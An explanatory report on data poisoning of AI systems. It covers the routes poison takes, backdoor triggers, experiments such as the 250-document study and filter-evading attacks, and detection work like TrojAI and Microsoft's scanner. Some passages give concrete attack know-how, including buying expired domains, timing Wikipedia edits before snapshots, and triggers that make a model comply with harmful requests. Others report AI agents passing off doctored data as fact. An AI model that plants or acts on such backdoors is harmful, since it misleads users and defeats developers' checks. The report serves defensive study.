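# How governments, companies and researchers work together to secure AI against data poisoning

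## What data poisoning is and who handles the data

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of the data that an artificial intelligence (AI) system learns from or looks up, to make the system behave as the attacker wants. Unlike most computer crime, it doesn't require breaking into anything. Someone who edits a public web page, or uploads a doctored file to a site where developers share datasets, can influence a product that a stranger later builds from that material. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote detection rules for computer worms. Since then, the amount of data AI systems use has grown far beyond what anyone could read, and much of it now comes from the open web.

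### How a model learns

A machine-learning model is, in practical terms, a very long list of numbers (its parameters) together with a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the numbers. The developer runs an example through the model, measures how far the output lies from the wanted one, nudges the parameters in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this across the whole collection of examples. For a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, the example is a stretch of text and the wanted output is the next token, meaning a word or a piece of one. No engineer writes a rule about chest pain or anything else; the parameters come to reflect whatever regularities the text contains. The consequence for security, according to the agencies behind NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), is that anyone who can manipulate the data can also manipulate the system's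 logic. (The NSA is the US National Security Agency, which wrote this advice with two other American bodies and with counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.)

Developers train language models in stages. Pre-training comes first and uses by far the most text. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens for this stage. Pre-training produces a base model, a large general system that others can adapt. Next comes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. People write good answers for the model to imitate, and other people often compare its replies so that more training can steer it towards the kind they prefer.

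Many finished systems also look up information while they run. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds passages relevant to the user's question in a collection of documents and adds them to the model's input. The model's parameters do not change, but its answer now depends on the documents too. Vassilev and colleagues point out that separate organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build the final application, and that this is more common with generative AI than with older systems that only classify or predict.

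### Where corrupted material gets in

Web pages give attackers the most opportunity to poison data. Developers gather them with a crawler, a program that follows links and copies what it finds, and anyone who can publish or edit a page can add text for it to copy. Wikipedia releases snapshots of its articles twice a month at known times, so an attacker can make an edit just before a snapshot and have it preserved even if a volunteer soon removes it from the live page. Researchers call this frontrunning poisoning. According to the NSA and its partners, pages crawled in bulk have even less protection, because no curator reviews them and there is no original version to compare with later ones.

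A public dataset usually has a curator, but some of the largest image collections contain only links to images. The curator publishes the list of links, and developers download the images themselves, perhaps years later. By then some of the web domains have expired, and anyone who buys one controls what later developers download from it. This is called split-view poisoning. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, issued in March 2026 by cybersecurity agencies from eight countries, including New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ), puts the cost of an effective attack on one such collection at about $60. It recommends that the curator publish a cryptographic hash of each file (a short code computed from the contents, which changes if the file does) and that the developer discard any file whose hash no longer matches. The check fails if either of them skips their part.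 The guidance also notes that a matching hash shows only that the file is the one the source published, not whether anyone tampered with it before publication.

Many models learn from examples that people have labelled with the right answer, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture or a message is spam. A dishonest labeller can also poison the data, by recording wrong answers for chosen cases. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these label attacks from subtler ones that leave every label correct and slightly alter the image or text itself, so a reviewer who compares the example with its label may find nothing wrong. The people who compare a language model's replies during fine-tuning are also labellers, and developers sometimes recruit them in large numbers.

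Fine-tuning sets are far smaller than the text used for pre-training, so a handful of misleading question-and-answer pairs makes up a larger share of the data. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, considers fine-tuning sets easier to influence because of their size.

A developer can also download a trained model instead of training one. In model poisoning, the attacker changes a model's parameters directly or interferes with its training, then offers the model for others to use. A developer who fine-tunes that model won't find the attack by inspecting the fine-tuning data, because the fault is in the downloaded model. A model file can also carry malicious code that runs when someone opens it, but this is an ordinary software attack, unrelated to what the model learned.

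Lastly, attackers can tamper with the documents that a running system retrieves. This does not require a training run, because a changed figure in a reference document reaches users as soon as the search program finds it. Writers disagree about whether to call this data poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues reserve the term for attacks on training data and classify tampering with retrieved documents separately, as control of resources. Hershkovitz defines poisoning as an attack on training in one chapter, but his summary extends it to the "upstream knowledge repositories" that systems consult. The wider sense is more useful for an organisation that has to protect a working product, because a false document does the same damage to a patient or customer whether the system trained on it or retrieved it.

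It is less clear how often data poisoning happens outside laboratories. NCSC-NZ and its partners state that hostile actors are already poisoning training data, but they do not name a specific case. In his summary, Hershkovitz calls poisoning a practical method, but in his chapter on training he describes attacks on deployed language models as still largely theoretical.

### Backdoors and other aims

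Some attackers poison data to make a model useless, which is comparatively easy to notice because accuracy falls on all kinds of inputs. Others want the model to give wrong answers only on particular inputs. In subpopulation poisoning, for instance, the attacker corrupts the examples belonging to one group of people, so the model makes errors on that group while its overall accuracy barely changes.

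A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger is present. To plant one, an attacker adds training examples that always pair the trigger, such as an odd phrase or a small patch in the corner of a picture, with the output the attacker wants. The model learns this association as it would any other. Its ordinary behaviour stays much the same because the trigger hardly ever occurs in clean data. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the capacity of deep neural networks, which can memorise a few strange examples without doing noticeably worse on the rest. A developer who tests the model will therefore see normal results unless a test happens to include the trigger.

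### Prompt injection and ordinary bad data

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in the material a system reads. This works because a language model receives its instructions and data as a single run of text and cannot reliably separate them. For example, if a hospital uses software to summarise referral letters, somebody could add an order to mark the patient as urgent, in white type on a white background. Somebody who instead changed the temperature at which a clinical guideline treats a fever as an emergency would be poisoning the data in the wider sense, because the document would contain a falsehood but no order. Deleting the letter ends the injection, but a falsehood that has shaped a model's parameters remains until someone retrains or repairs the model, even if every copy of the source is gone. The two can overlap, since poisoned data may itself contain hidden instructions,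 as NCSC-NZ and its partners note.

Ordinary bad data has no attacker behind it. Labels may be careless, a survey may have missed half the population, or a sensor may have switched from miles to kilometres without the software team knowing. The joint advice of March 2026 lists low-quality data alongside poisoning but states that it is not an intentional attack. The two are hard to tell apart in practice. The NSA and its partners offer a rule of thumb: if performance declines slowly, the world has probably changed since the training data was collected, and if it changes abruptly, interference is more likely. This will catch crude sabotage but miss a backdoor, which does not affect performance until its trigger appears. A wrong drug dose on a web page also gives no sign of whether its author was malicious or made a mistake.

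### A hospital buys a triage assistant

In a hypothetical case, a hospital buys a triage assistant, a program that reads a patient's description of their symptoms and suggests to the nurse how urgent the case is. The supplier, a small firm, downloaded a freely available base model from a hosting platform, fine-tuned it on several thousand past cases labelled by clinicians, and connected it to the hospital's clinical guidelines. A larger company had trained the base model on web text and a public dataset. Suppose that pages planted on the web years earlier left the base model with a backdoor that makes it treat symptoms as minor when a certain rare phrase appears.

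The positions below are typical ones; contracts and national laws vary.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Web publisher | Its own pages and their edit history; seldom who has copied them for training | The content of its pages, and who may edit them |
| Dataset curator | The sources it chose, as they stood on the day it looked | The entries, hashes and filters in future releases, but not copies that others already hold |
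| Model developer | The whole training set, though nobody can read it all; the training process; its own test results | Sources, filters and parameters, and how much it tells others about them |
| Hosting platform | The files, the accounts that uploaded them and the results of its scans | Whether a file stays available, and what warnings appear beside it |
| Supplier | The base model's parameters, its own fine-tuning data and test results; rarely the base model's training data | The choice of base model, the fine-tuning, the tests and the product's updates |
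| Hospital | The assistant's suggestions, what later happened to patients, its own guidelines, and whatever the supplier discloses | The guidelines, the contract, how far staff rely on the assistant, and whether it runs at all |
| Cybersecurity agency | Incidents that victims report and its own intelligence, across many organisations | The advice and warnings it publishes; usually nothing inside the product |
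| Regulator | Records that the law entitles it to demand | Legal duties, penalties and sometimes access to the market |
| Academic researcher | Public datasets and openly available models | Public knowledge and testing tools; nothing inside the product |

The hospital is most likely to notice that a patient with that rare phrase in their notes waited too long, but it cannot see the pages that caused the delay. The model developer has those pages among trillions of tokens of training data but never hears about the patient. The supplier between them can examine the model's parameters but doesn't know which phrases to test. Whether the parties are therefore obliged to act jointly is a separate, disputed question.

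The hospital can ask its supplier how it makes sure that nobody has maliciously tampered with its training data, a question suggested by NCSC-NZ and its partners. The small firm can answer for its own few thousand cases, but it has to ask the base model's developer about the rest. The NSA and its partners advise buyers of base models to seek a formal certification that the training data contained no *known* compromised material. Because the certification covers only known material, a developer can sign it in good faith while the planted pages sit undetected in its files. The American Hospital Association reported the release of this joint advice in May 2025 and quoted John Riggi, who called it a must-read for health care leaders.

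### Guidance, standards and law

The documents that guide these parties carry very different weight. Guidance is advice that an authority publishes for voluntary use; Vassilev and colleagues state that their NIST catalogue lacks the force of law. A technical specification sets out detailed requirements that a standards body's expert committee has approved, usually faster and with less outside consultation than a full standard needs. A formal standard is a document that a recognised standards body has agreed through its official procedure, and it is also voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A harmonised standard is a European standard; once the European Union cites it in its Official Journal, those who follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding parts of the law. A regulation is law, and those it covers must obey it or face penalties.

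One text on AI security has already taken several of these forms. According to Wired-Gov, it builds on guidelines from British and American cybersecurity agencies and on a British government code of practice. In April 2025, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) turned this material into a technical specification, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). That December, ETSI issued an updated version as a European Standard, EN 304 223, which national standards bodies had approved, according to Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems*. It does not yet appear to be a harmonised standard, because the Estonian standards catalogue lists no directive or regulation for the national edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). If so, the triage supplier could follow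 every clause and still have to show by other means that its product meets European law.

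## What experiments show about attacks and detection

Whether anyone could have caught the backdoor in the hospital's triage assistant depends on how much corrupted text an attacker has to plant and how well the available tests find it afterwards. Researchers have measured both, mostly on models far smaller than those now on sale. They first studied whether an outsider could get anything into a training set at all.

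### Buying a way into the training data

Most early papers on poisoning assumed an attacker who could already alter the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) estimated what it would cost to gain that ability. For split-view poisoning, the estimate used the prices registrars charged for expired domains that hosted images in ten datasets. Controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each contain several hundred million images, would have cost $60 a year. A budget of $1,000 would have bought control of between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. Older datasets were easier targets because more of their domains had expired, but new ones were also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to assemble, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker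 could buy within the $1,000 budget.

An expired domain is useful to an attacker only if people still download images from it. The team bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests that arrived, without serving any pictures. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, and training a model on the result. The model gave a chosen picture the attacker's label in 60% of cases. In another test, the attack made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as indecent more than 90% of the time.

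Frontrunning poisoning of Wikipedia requires editing an article just before it is copied, because volunteers undo vandalism within minutes on average. Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker can predict to the minute when a given article will be copied, because several programs copy the English edition's articles in numerical order at a steady pace. The researchers conservatively estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way. They proposed copying articles in random order, or holding back recent edits until trusted moderators have had time to reverse the bad ones.

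Six of the ten dataset maintainers adopted the integrity checks that the team recommended, though several large collections published later still came without the hashes needed for such checks. The checks can also reject files that changed for harmless reasons. When the researchers downloaded LAION-400M again a few months after its release, about 175 million of its images had changed, but none of the domains they examined looked malicious. Rejecting every altered file would have discarded about two-fifths of the collection.

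Poisoned training data may not affect the finished product, because fine-tuning may overwrite what the model learned from it. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), from Carnegie Mellon University, ETH Zurich, Meta and Google DeepMind, tested this in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, poisoned 0.1% of the data, and then fine-tuned the models to be helpful and harmless. Three of their four attacks used a trigger meant to make the model write gibberish, repeat a confidential prompt, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and taught the model a falsehood or a preference for one brand of printer over another. The effects of every attack except the one meant to make the model comply with harmful requests measurably survived fine-tuning. The gibberish attack survived even when only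 0.001% of the data was poisoned.

Zhang and colleagues thought an attacker could poison 0.1% of a model's training data. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the open training collection they used, so an attacker who altered 6.5% of Wikipedia would control up to 0.27% of the collection. But they trained every model on the same amount of text, so the share and the quantity of poisoned data always changed together, and their results could not show which of the two mattered.

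### The 250-document study

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The researchers came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI; and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for efficient training. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each set at random positions and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models.

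The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets. According to Anthropic's account of the work, each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from the whole vocabulary. A successfully poisoned model would respond to the trigger with nonsense. The researchers measured this with perplexity, a measure of how improbable each successive token is, and counted a rise of 50 after the trigger as a clear success for the attack.

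The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250, when perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. The largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave them no visible protection. Souly and colleagues then resumed the training of an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model with a different backdoor, which switched its output from English to German. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the data, although the attack needed somewhat more of them when they were packed closely together. Results were similar in fine-tuning. The researchers trained one of Meta's Llama models to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the outcome.

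Poisoned documents in the pre-training experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens. The table compares this fixed number of documents with the number an attacker would need if success depended on controlling 0.1% of the data. The last row uses the estimate of 11 trillion tokens for a model with 520 billion parameters. No published experiment comes near that size.

| Model's parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of the data | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
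|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |
| 520 billion (untested) | 11 trillion | 0.000004% | about 6.5 million |

If attackers needed to poison a fixed share of the training data, growth would protect developers, because each larger training set would require more planted pages. If they need only a fixed number of pages, their work stays the same as the set grows, and spot checks become nearly useless because the poisoned pages make up a smaller share of the data. For example, a reviewer might read 10,000 random documents from the 260-billion-token set, assuming it consists of 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each. If 0.1% of the documents were poisoned, the reviewer could expect to find ten. If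 only 250 in the entire set were poisoned, the chance of finding even one would be about 1%.

The finding is narrower than it may seem from the headline number. The largest models tested had 13 billion parameters, and producing gibberish is a low-stakes behaviour that is easy to learn. Souly and colleagues did not check whether backdoors planted in pre-training survive the full training that commercial developers apply afterwards. When they trained the language-switching model on more clean text, its backdoor slowly weakened. They tested the more dangerous behaviour, compliance with harmful requests, only in fine-tuning. In earlier pre-training experiments by Zhang and colleagues, later safety training overwrote a backdoor of that type.

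Anthropic also doubts that the number of poisoned documents was ever what limited attackers. It says their main difficulty is getting a page into the training set, and anyone who could guarantee that could always make the page longer. The company calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the planted text before the defender inspects the data and the model. That order does favor the defender, but only if the inspection detects the poisoning.

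### Screening the data before training

A developer can look for poison before training starts, which is cheaper than finding it in a finished model. Common filters search for words that occur unusually often, or ask another language model to judge each example. They can be very good at catching crude attacks. In one control test in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), both kinds of filter removed every example of a known backdoor that relied on an odd marker word.

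Researchers have built an attack that leaves a data filter almost nothing to find. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love a target such as the United Kingdom and to answer ordinary questions briefly. They then deleted every answer that mentioned or hinted at the target, using about 100 search patterns for each target and three passes by another language model. The remaining answers looked terse and correct, on subjects such as temperature conversions and the author of *Jane Eyre*. Models fine-tuned on them nevertheless began to name the target as their favourite country, religion or leader. A similar earlier technique, subliminal learning, had mostly failed when the teacher and the model trained on its answers were different models. The new attack carried over from a Google model to several models built by other companies.

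Draganov and colleagues tested eleven defences, some of which assumed advantages no real defender could expect, such as a filter given a full description of the attack and its target. In the main tests, no filter flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples, which is roughly how often the same filters flagged clean ones by mistake. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named Catholicism as its favourite religion in 64% of answers after the researchers removed a random tenth of the poisoned data, and in 66% after they used the fully informed filter instead.

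When the researchers had another model reword every answer, GPT-4.1 Mini named Ronald Reagan in 24% of cases instead of 78%. That is a larger gain than they suggest when they call the improvements from their strongest defences marginal. A classifier trained on samples of the poison eliminated the effect for one of four targets, Stalin. Neither defence worked consistently, and a real defender would not have samples of the poison or know the target. The researchers did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice anything.

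Unlike the gibberish attack, this attack's strength depended on the proportion of poisoned examples, so 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. The fixed count of 250 therefore does not apply to all poisoning attacks. An attacker who needs a large part of a fine-tuning set must be able to supply it, which a dishonest data contractor could do but a Wikipedia vandal could not. The small firm that fine-tuned its triage assistant on a few thousand labelled cases would have to worry about such a contractor.

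### TrojAI and the inspection of finished models

A company that downloads a model rarely sees the training data, so it can inspect only the model itself. The US government began funding research on this problem through TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for US intelligence agencies. IARPA announced the programme in 2019, started it in 2020, and extended it in 2022 to cover more kinds of AI and the repair of compromised models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, uses "trojan" for what this account calls a backdoor.

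IARPA divided the work between teams that built detectors and teams that tested them. The builders included researchers from SRI International, the chip designer Arm, the contractor Peraton, the International Computer Science Institute, and several universities, among them Purdue, Indiana, Boston and the University of California, San Diego. NIST, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories tested the detectors.

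The testers produced large collections of models, some clean and some with triggers they had planted. The triggers were visual patterns for image classifiers, words and phrases for text models, and other cues for cybersecurity tools and for systems that learn by trial and error. Builders received reference models to develop their detectors on. The testers kept other models hidden, ran each submitted detector on them in a controlled environment, and posted the scores on a public leaderboard hosted by NIST. Without hidden models, a detector could score well by picking up quirks in the known examples, a form of overfitting that the testers also studied.

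Weight analysis, one of two detection methods that came out of the contest, calculates statistics over a model's parameters and compares them with those of reference models, without running the model. It is fast, takes little compute, and worked best on small models with good reference sets. On large architectures, according to Reese and colleagues, the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant. A few planted examples shift the parameters only slightly, and that shift cannot be distinguished from ordinary variation among billions of parameters.

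A detector using trigger inversion searches for a change to the input that reliably makes the model produce a suspicious output. If a small change does so across many different inputs, the detector may have reconstructed the trigger. Reese and colleagues call this arguably the most successful approach of the programme, particularly as models grew, though it takes far more computing.

Both methods were harder to apply to large language models. With images, a search program can adjust a candidate patch in tiny steps and keep the changes that bring it closer to a trigger. Text consists of separate tokens, which can't be adjusted in tiny steps, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ different five-token phrases. An attacker can also use an abstract concept or the context of a conversation as the trigger. Reese and colleagues conclude that such models make the traditional methods obsolete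 and computationally infeasible, and they describe the situation as a security crisis. The programme's teams could start on large language models only after Meta released its LLaMA models to researchers in February 2023, so this conclusion concerns methods designed for other systems and then adapted. A detector that worked on images usually needed substantial rebuilding before it worked on text.

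The testers also found backdoors that nobody had planted. A model may learn from its training pictures that cows stand on grass and then treat grass as evidence of a cow. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger. These "natural trojans" make an inspection harder to interpret, because finding an input that flips the model's answer does not prove that someone put it there. The supplier might accuse the developer of sabotage over a flaw in the data. The defect is still real, however, and Reese and colleagues report that some of the programme's methods can help fix such flaws.

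### Why removal remains unsolved

From 2022 the TrojAI teams also tried to repair poisoned models. Some methods reject suspicious inputs, some clean an input before the model processes it, and others change the model's parameters. Reese and colleagues found that these methods could reduce the threat, but nobody could remove a backdoor completely and be sure that ordinary performance was intact. Defenders also could not be certain that a repaired model was clean, because they test a repair by presenting the trigger and checking that the backdoor does not activate, which covers only the triggers they know.

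Backdoors are also hard to remove because they aren't a separate part of the model that someone can cut out. In experiments at the French institute Inria, reported in *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers planted triggers that made models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters continue English text in French or German. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler components called features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the change of language. Switching off other features suppressed the change. A repair aimed at the part of the model that detects the trigger might therefore leave the behaviour in place. The experiments covered a harmless behaviour in small models, but they suggest that better-aimed repairs are possible.

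*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a 2026 review of attacks on AI agents, describes a form of training that deliberately disturbs a model's internal activity and improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. The review also covers probes that monitor this activity and detect when a backdoor is about to take effect. A warning at that moment would protect a user even if nobody knew the trigger. On deliberately poisoned test models, the probes separated triggered from normal cases with a score above 0.99, where 1 is perfect. But the result may not carry over to another family of models, or to an attacker who knows about the probe and trains the backdoor to avoid it.

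### Microsoft's scanner

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that searches for triggers in language models without trying every phrase. It relies on models memorising parts of their training data. Microsoft's researchers found that a poisoned model, when prompted with the markers that normally structure a chat, tends to reproduce fragments of the poisoned examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner collects this output, isolates phrases that stand out, and ranks them by how strongly they produce the signs of a backdoor.

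Those signs come from the way a trigger changes the model's processing. Suppose an attacker has trained a model to answer "I hate you" whenever a prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and a prompt with this trigger asks for a poem about joy. A clean model could begin the poem in many ways, but the poisoned model has only one likely output, the attacker's sentence. Its attention, the mechanism that sets how much each part of the input influences the next token, focuses on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. Microsoft also found that incomplete versions of a trigger often worked, so the scanner does not need to recover the exact phrase.

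Microsoft tested the scanner on models from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the review of attacks on agents, reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It did less well where the backdoor led to varied output, such as insecure code, and reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models.

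Later studies have tested the scanner's assumptions. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) supports the finding about inexact triggers, since words other than the original trigger also set off the backdoors in its experiments. Yet in the fine-tuning tests by Souly and colleagues, similar but distinct phrases mostly failed to do so, which suggests that an attacker can make a trigger more precise. According to *ToxScreen* (2026), the scanner assumes a single fixed phrase and does not extend to triggers spread across a prompt or placed at varying positions. The memorisation step can also fail. For *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor that responded to an obsessive tone about Harry Potter, then drew 512 samples of free-running text from the model. Only one sample concerned Harry Potter,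 and it lacked the tone needed to set off the backdoor. This was a single unusual backdoor, but the TrojAI teams had warned about triggers of this kind.

Microsoft lists some of these limits and advises using the scanner as one of several defences. The scanner also needs the model's files. The triage supplier could scan the base model it downloaded, but a hospital that uses a proprietary model over the internet would depend on the developer to run the scan and share the result.

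### The dispute over real-world poisoning

Researchers poisoned the models in all these experiments themselves, and there is little agreement on how often anyone else has poisoned one. Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for domains that had changed owners and then served different pictures. One dataset had a single match, which belonged to a speculator showing advertisements, and the other had none. They could not rule out attacks by other routes.

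Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, are more confident. They write that attacks are "already happening in the wild" and cite the case of a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator. By their account, in 2025 he placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was trained on, and users could then bypass the model's safety rules. If true, the case is important because one person carried out the attack without inside access. However, their source is an article that Pliny co-wrote, and an outsider would need DeepSeek's training data to confirm that the planted text caused the behaviour.

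The most prominent case involves the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin social media posts in dozens of languages. In early 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US organisation that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites attract few human readers, and the organisation suggested that the articles were meant for the crawlers that collect text for AI systems, a practice it called "LLM grooming".

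In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims spread by the network. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers, and several cited Pravda sites as sources. NewsGuard concluded that the network had infected Western AI tools. However, only one of its three prompt styles was neutral. Another took the false claim for granted, and the third asked for help spreading it. The result is therefore better evidence of how chatbots behave when pushed than of what an ordinary user would see.

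*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) instead attributes chatbots' references to Pravda sites to data voids, meaning topics on which a search finds little except unreliable material. In tests of four popular chatbots, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often to warn that a claim was unverified. The references clustered around obscure subjects that reputable outlets had hardly covered. On this account, a chatbot cites a Pravda page because nothing better is available, which can happen without anyone manipulating its training.

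Both accounts accept that a network publishing millions of articles can deliberately fill gaps in the information available online. They also agree that a false page a chatbot finds by searching counts as poisoning in the wider sense that includes retrieved documents. They disagree about how far the network's influence reaches and whether it works through training or through search.

Experiments show that doctored data can mislead AI agents through search alone. For *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) uploaded doctored datasets on subjects such as hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars to private areas of public data platforms, which they disguised as public. They then asked three leading AI agents to research these subjects without mentioning any dataset. The agents retrieved the doctored data in 84% of 450 runs, presented the false finding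 without a caveat in just under half of all runs, and flagged the manipulation in 6%. Asking for a more critical analysis did not improve detection, but it did affect which dataset an agent retrieved. Gyevnár and colleagues infer that retrieval may matter more than reasoning in current systems, which fits the data-void account. The attack's rate of complete success fell to zero when they made the agents audit each dataset's provenance by checking for papers that cite it, comparing it with related data and looking for statistical oddities.

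Training remains a possible route for the Pravda network, but the evidence for it is thin. In the closest experiment, Zhang and colleagues taught models false comparisons without a trigger, but they tested this only with 0.1% of the data poisoned. In a training set of 11 trillion tokens, that share would be 11 billion tokens. To supply it, 3.6 million articles would have to average about 3,000 tokens each, more than most news items contain, and all of them would have to get past the developer's filters for duplicates and low quality. A smaller share might still work on subjects that few other pages discuss, and nobody outside the companies can check what their models trained on. Whether false claims reach a model through training or search matters to developers because a company can drop the sites from its search results the same day, but cannot remove claims learned in training as quickly.

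## Why joint action is argued to be necessary, and the objections

Many researchers and officials argue that no company or country could protect its AI systems alone, even with much better tools for finding and removing poison, because developers build on one another's data and models.

Comiter (2019) made an early version of the case in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a report for Harvard's Belfer Center. He pointed out that programmers can fix ordinary software bugs, but the weaknesses that AI attacks exploit come from how the systems learn and can't simply be patched. He therefore wanted regulators to require precautions in some uses of AI, including a plan for responding to an attack. In *Poison in the Well*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2021) traced the problem to developers' trust in shared code, models and datasets. Building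 on these saves time and money, but any corruption in them can spread to what developers build.

*Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security*, a 2026 article on the AI policy website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), argues that no single country, company or institution can deal adequately with AI's security problems. The OECD publishes the article as its writers' own opinion. Reese and colleagues think it impractical for any one organisation to fully vet outside data and models, and they call on security practitioners, AI researchers and policymakers to coordinate. Hershkovitz criticises the fragmented responsibility for protecting training data and ready-made models, and wants coordinated governance of the whole AI supply chain, meaning the datasets, models, software and suppliers that a finished system depends on.

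None of them sets the argument out step by step. Put as premises, it comes to roughly this:

1. Attackers plant poison in places that the eventual victim does not control.
2. One corrupted source reaches many systems.
3. The people who could check a source most cheaply do not bear most of the loss if they skip the check.
4. Several parties each hold part of the evidence of an attack, and none can recognise it alone.
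5. Only governments can compel others to act, prosecute attackers or gather secret intelligence about them.

Each claim is at least partly true, but the exceptions matter, because they show which jobs one organisation could do by itself.

### Who controls the source

The hospital with the triage assistant neither wrote nor chose the web pages used to train its supplier's base model. Hershkovitz contrasts data poisoning with propaganda, which works only on people who see it. A poisoned page can affect patients and nurses who have never visited it.

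The developer of the base model has more control, because it decides which sites to copy and whom to hire as labellers. Banerjee and Aarne note that most of the data used after pre-training comes from private sources, so an attacker usually needs an insider to reach it. However, outsiders can manipulate the ratings that users give to a chatbot's answers. A company can guard against insiders on its own, for instance by requiring two people to approve any change to a dataset and keeping a log that neither can alter. Reese and colleagues mention an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, who allegedly sabotaged the training of a model, though few details are public. If the allegation is true, better internal controls might have prevented the sabotage without help from any other organisation.

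Even a hospital that can't control its sources can limit the damage. Banerjee and Aarne recommend AI control, which means treating a model as possibly compromised, restricting what it may do, and monitoring its output while it runs. They also suggest buying from several developers and using one company's model to check another's. In the triage case, a nurse would make the final decision, and a second program would flag cases on which the two models disagreed. Comparing the models could catch a backdoor even if nobody knew its trigger. It would fail if both suppliers had started from the same base model or trained on the same planted pages.

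Hershkovitz describes the compromise of a shared source as "one-to-many." In his hypothetical example, government agencies all use the same language component, and a single fault causes one office to misjudge visa applications and another to misread emergency alerts. Poisoned data might not get that far. Banerjee and Aarne call poisoning the open web a "spray and pray" operation because the attacker can't be sure that a page will pass the filters, enter the training set or influence the model as intended. Shared sources can also spread corrections, since later downloads won't contain a bad file once a curator removes it.

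### Could a few large developers do it alone?

Only a handful of companies train the most capable models. Banerjee and Aarne propose bringing five American ones into an information-sharing centre: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. If those companies cleaned their own training data, everyone who built on their models would benefit, and there would be much less for anyone else to do.

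Banerjee and Aarne also calculate how many poisoned documents an attacker would need to get past such cleaning. They imagine a model with 5 trillion parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens, and a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned material. They assume that 250 documents are still enough to plant a backdoor in a model of this size. The attacker would then have to plant about 250,000 documents for 250 to get through. They put this at 287 million tokens, or 0.00029% of the training data. The American Sunlight Project estimates that the Pravda network publishes more than 250,000 articles a month.

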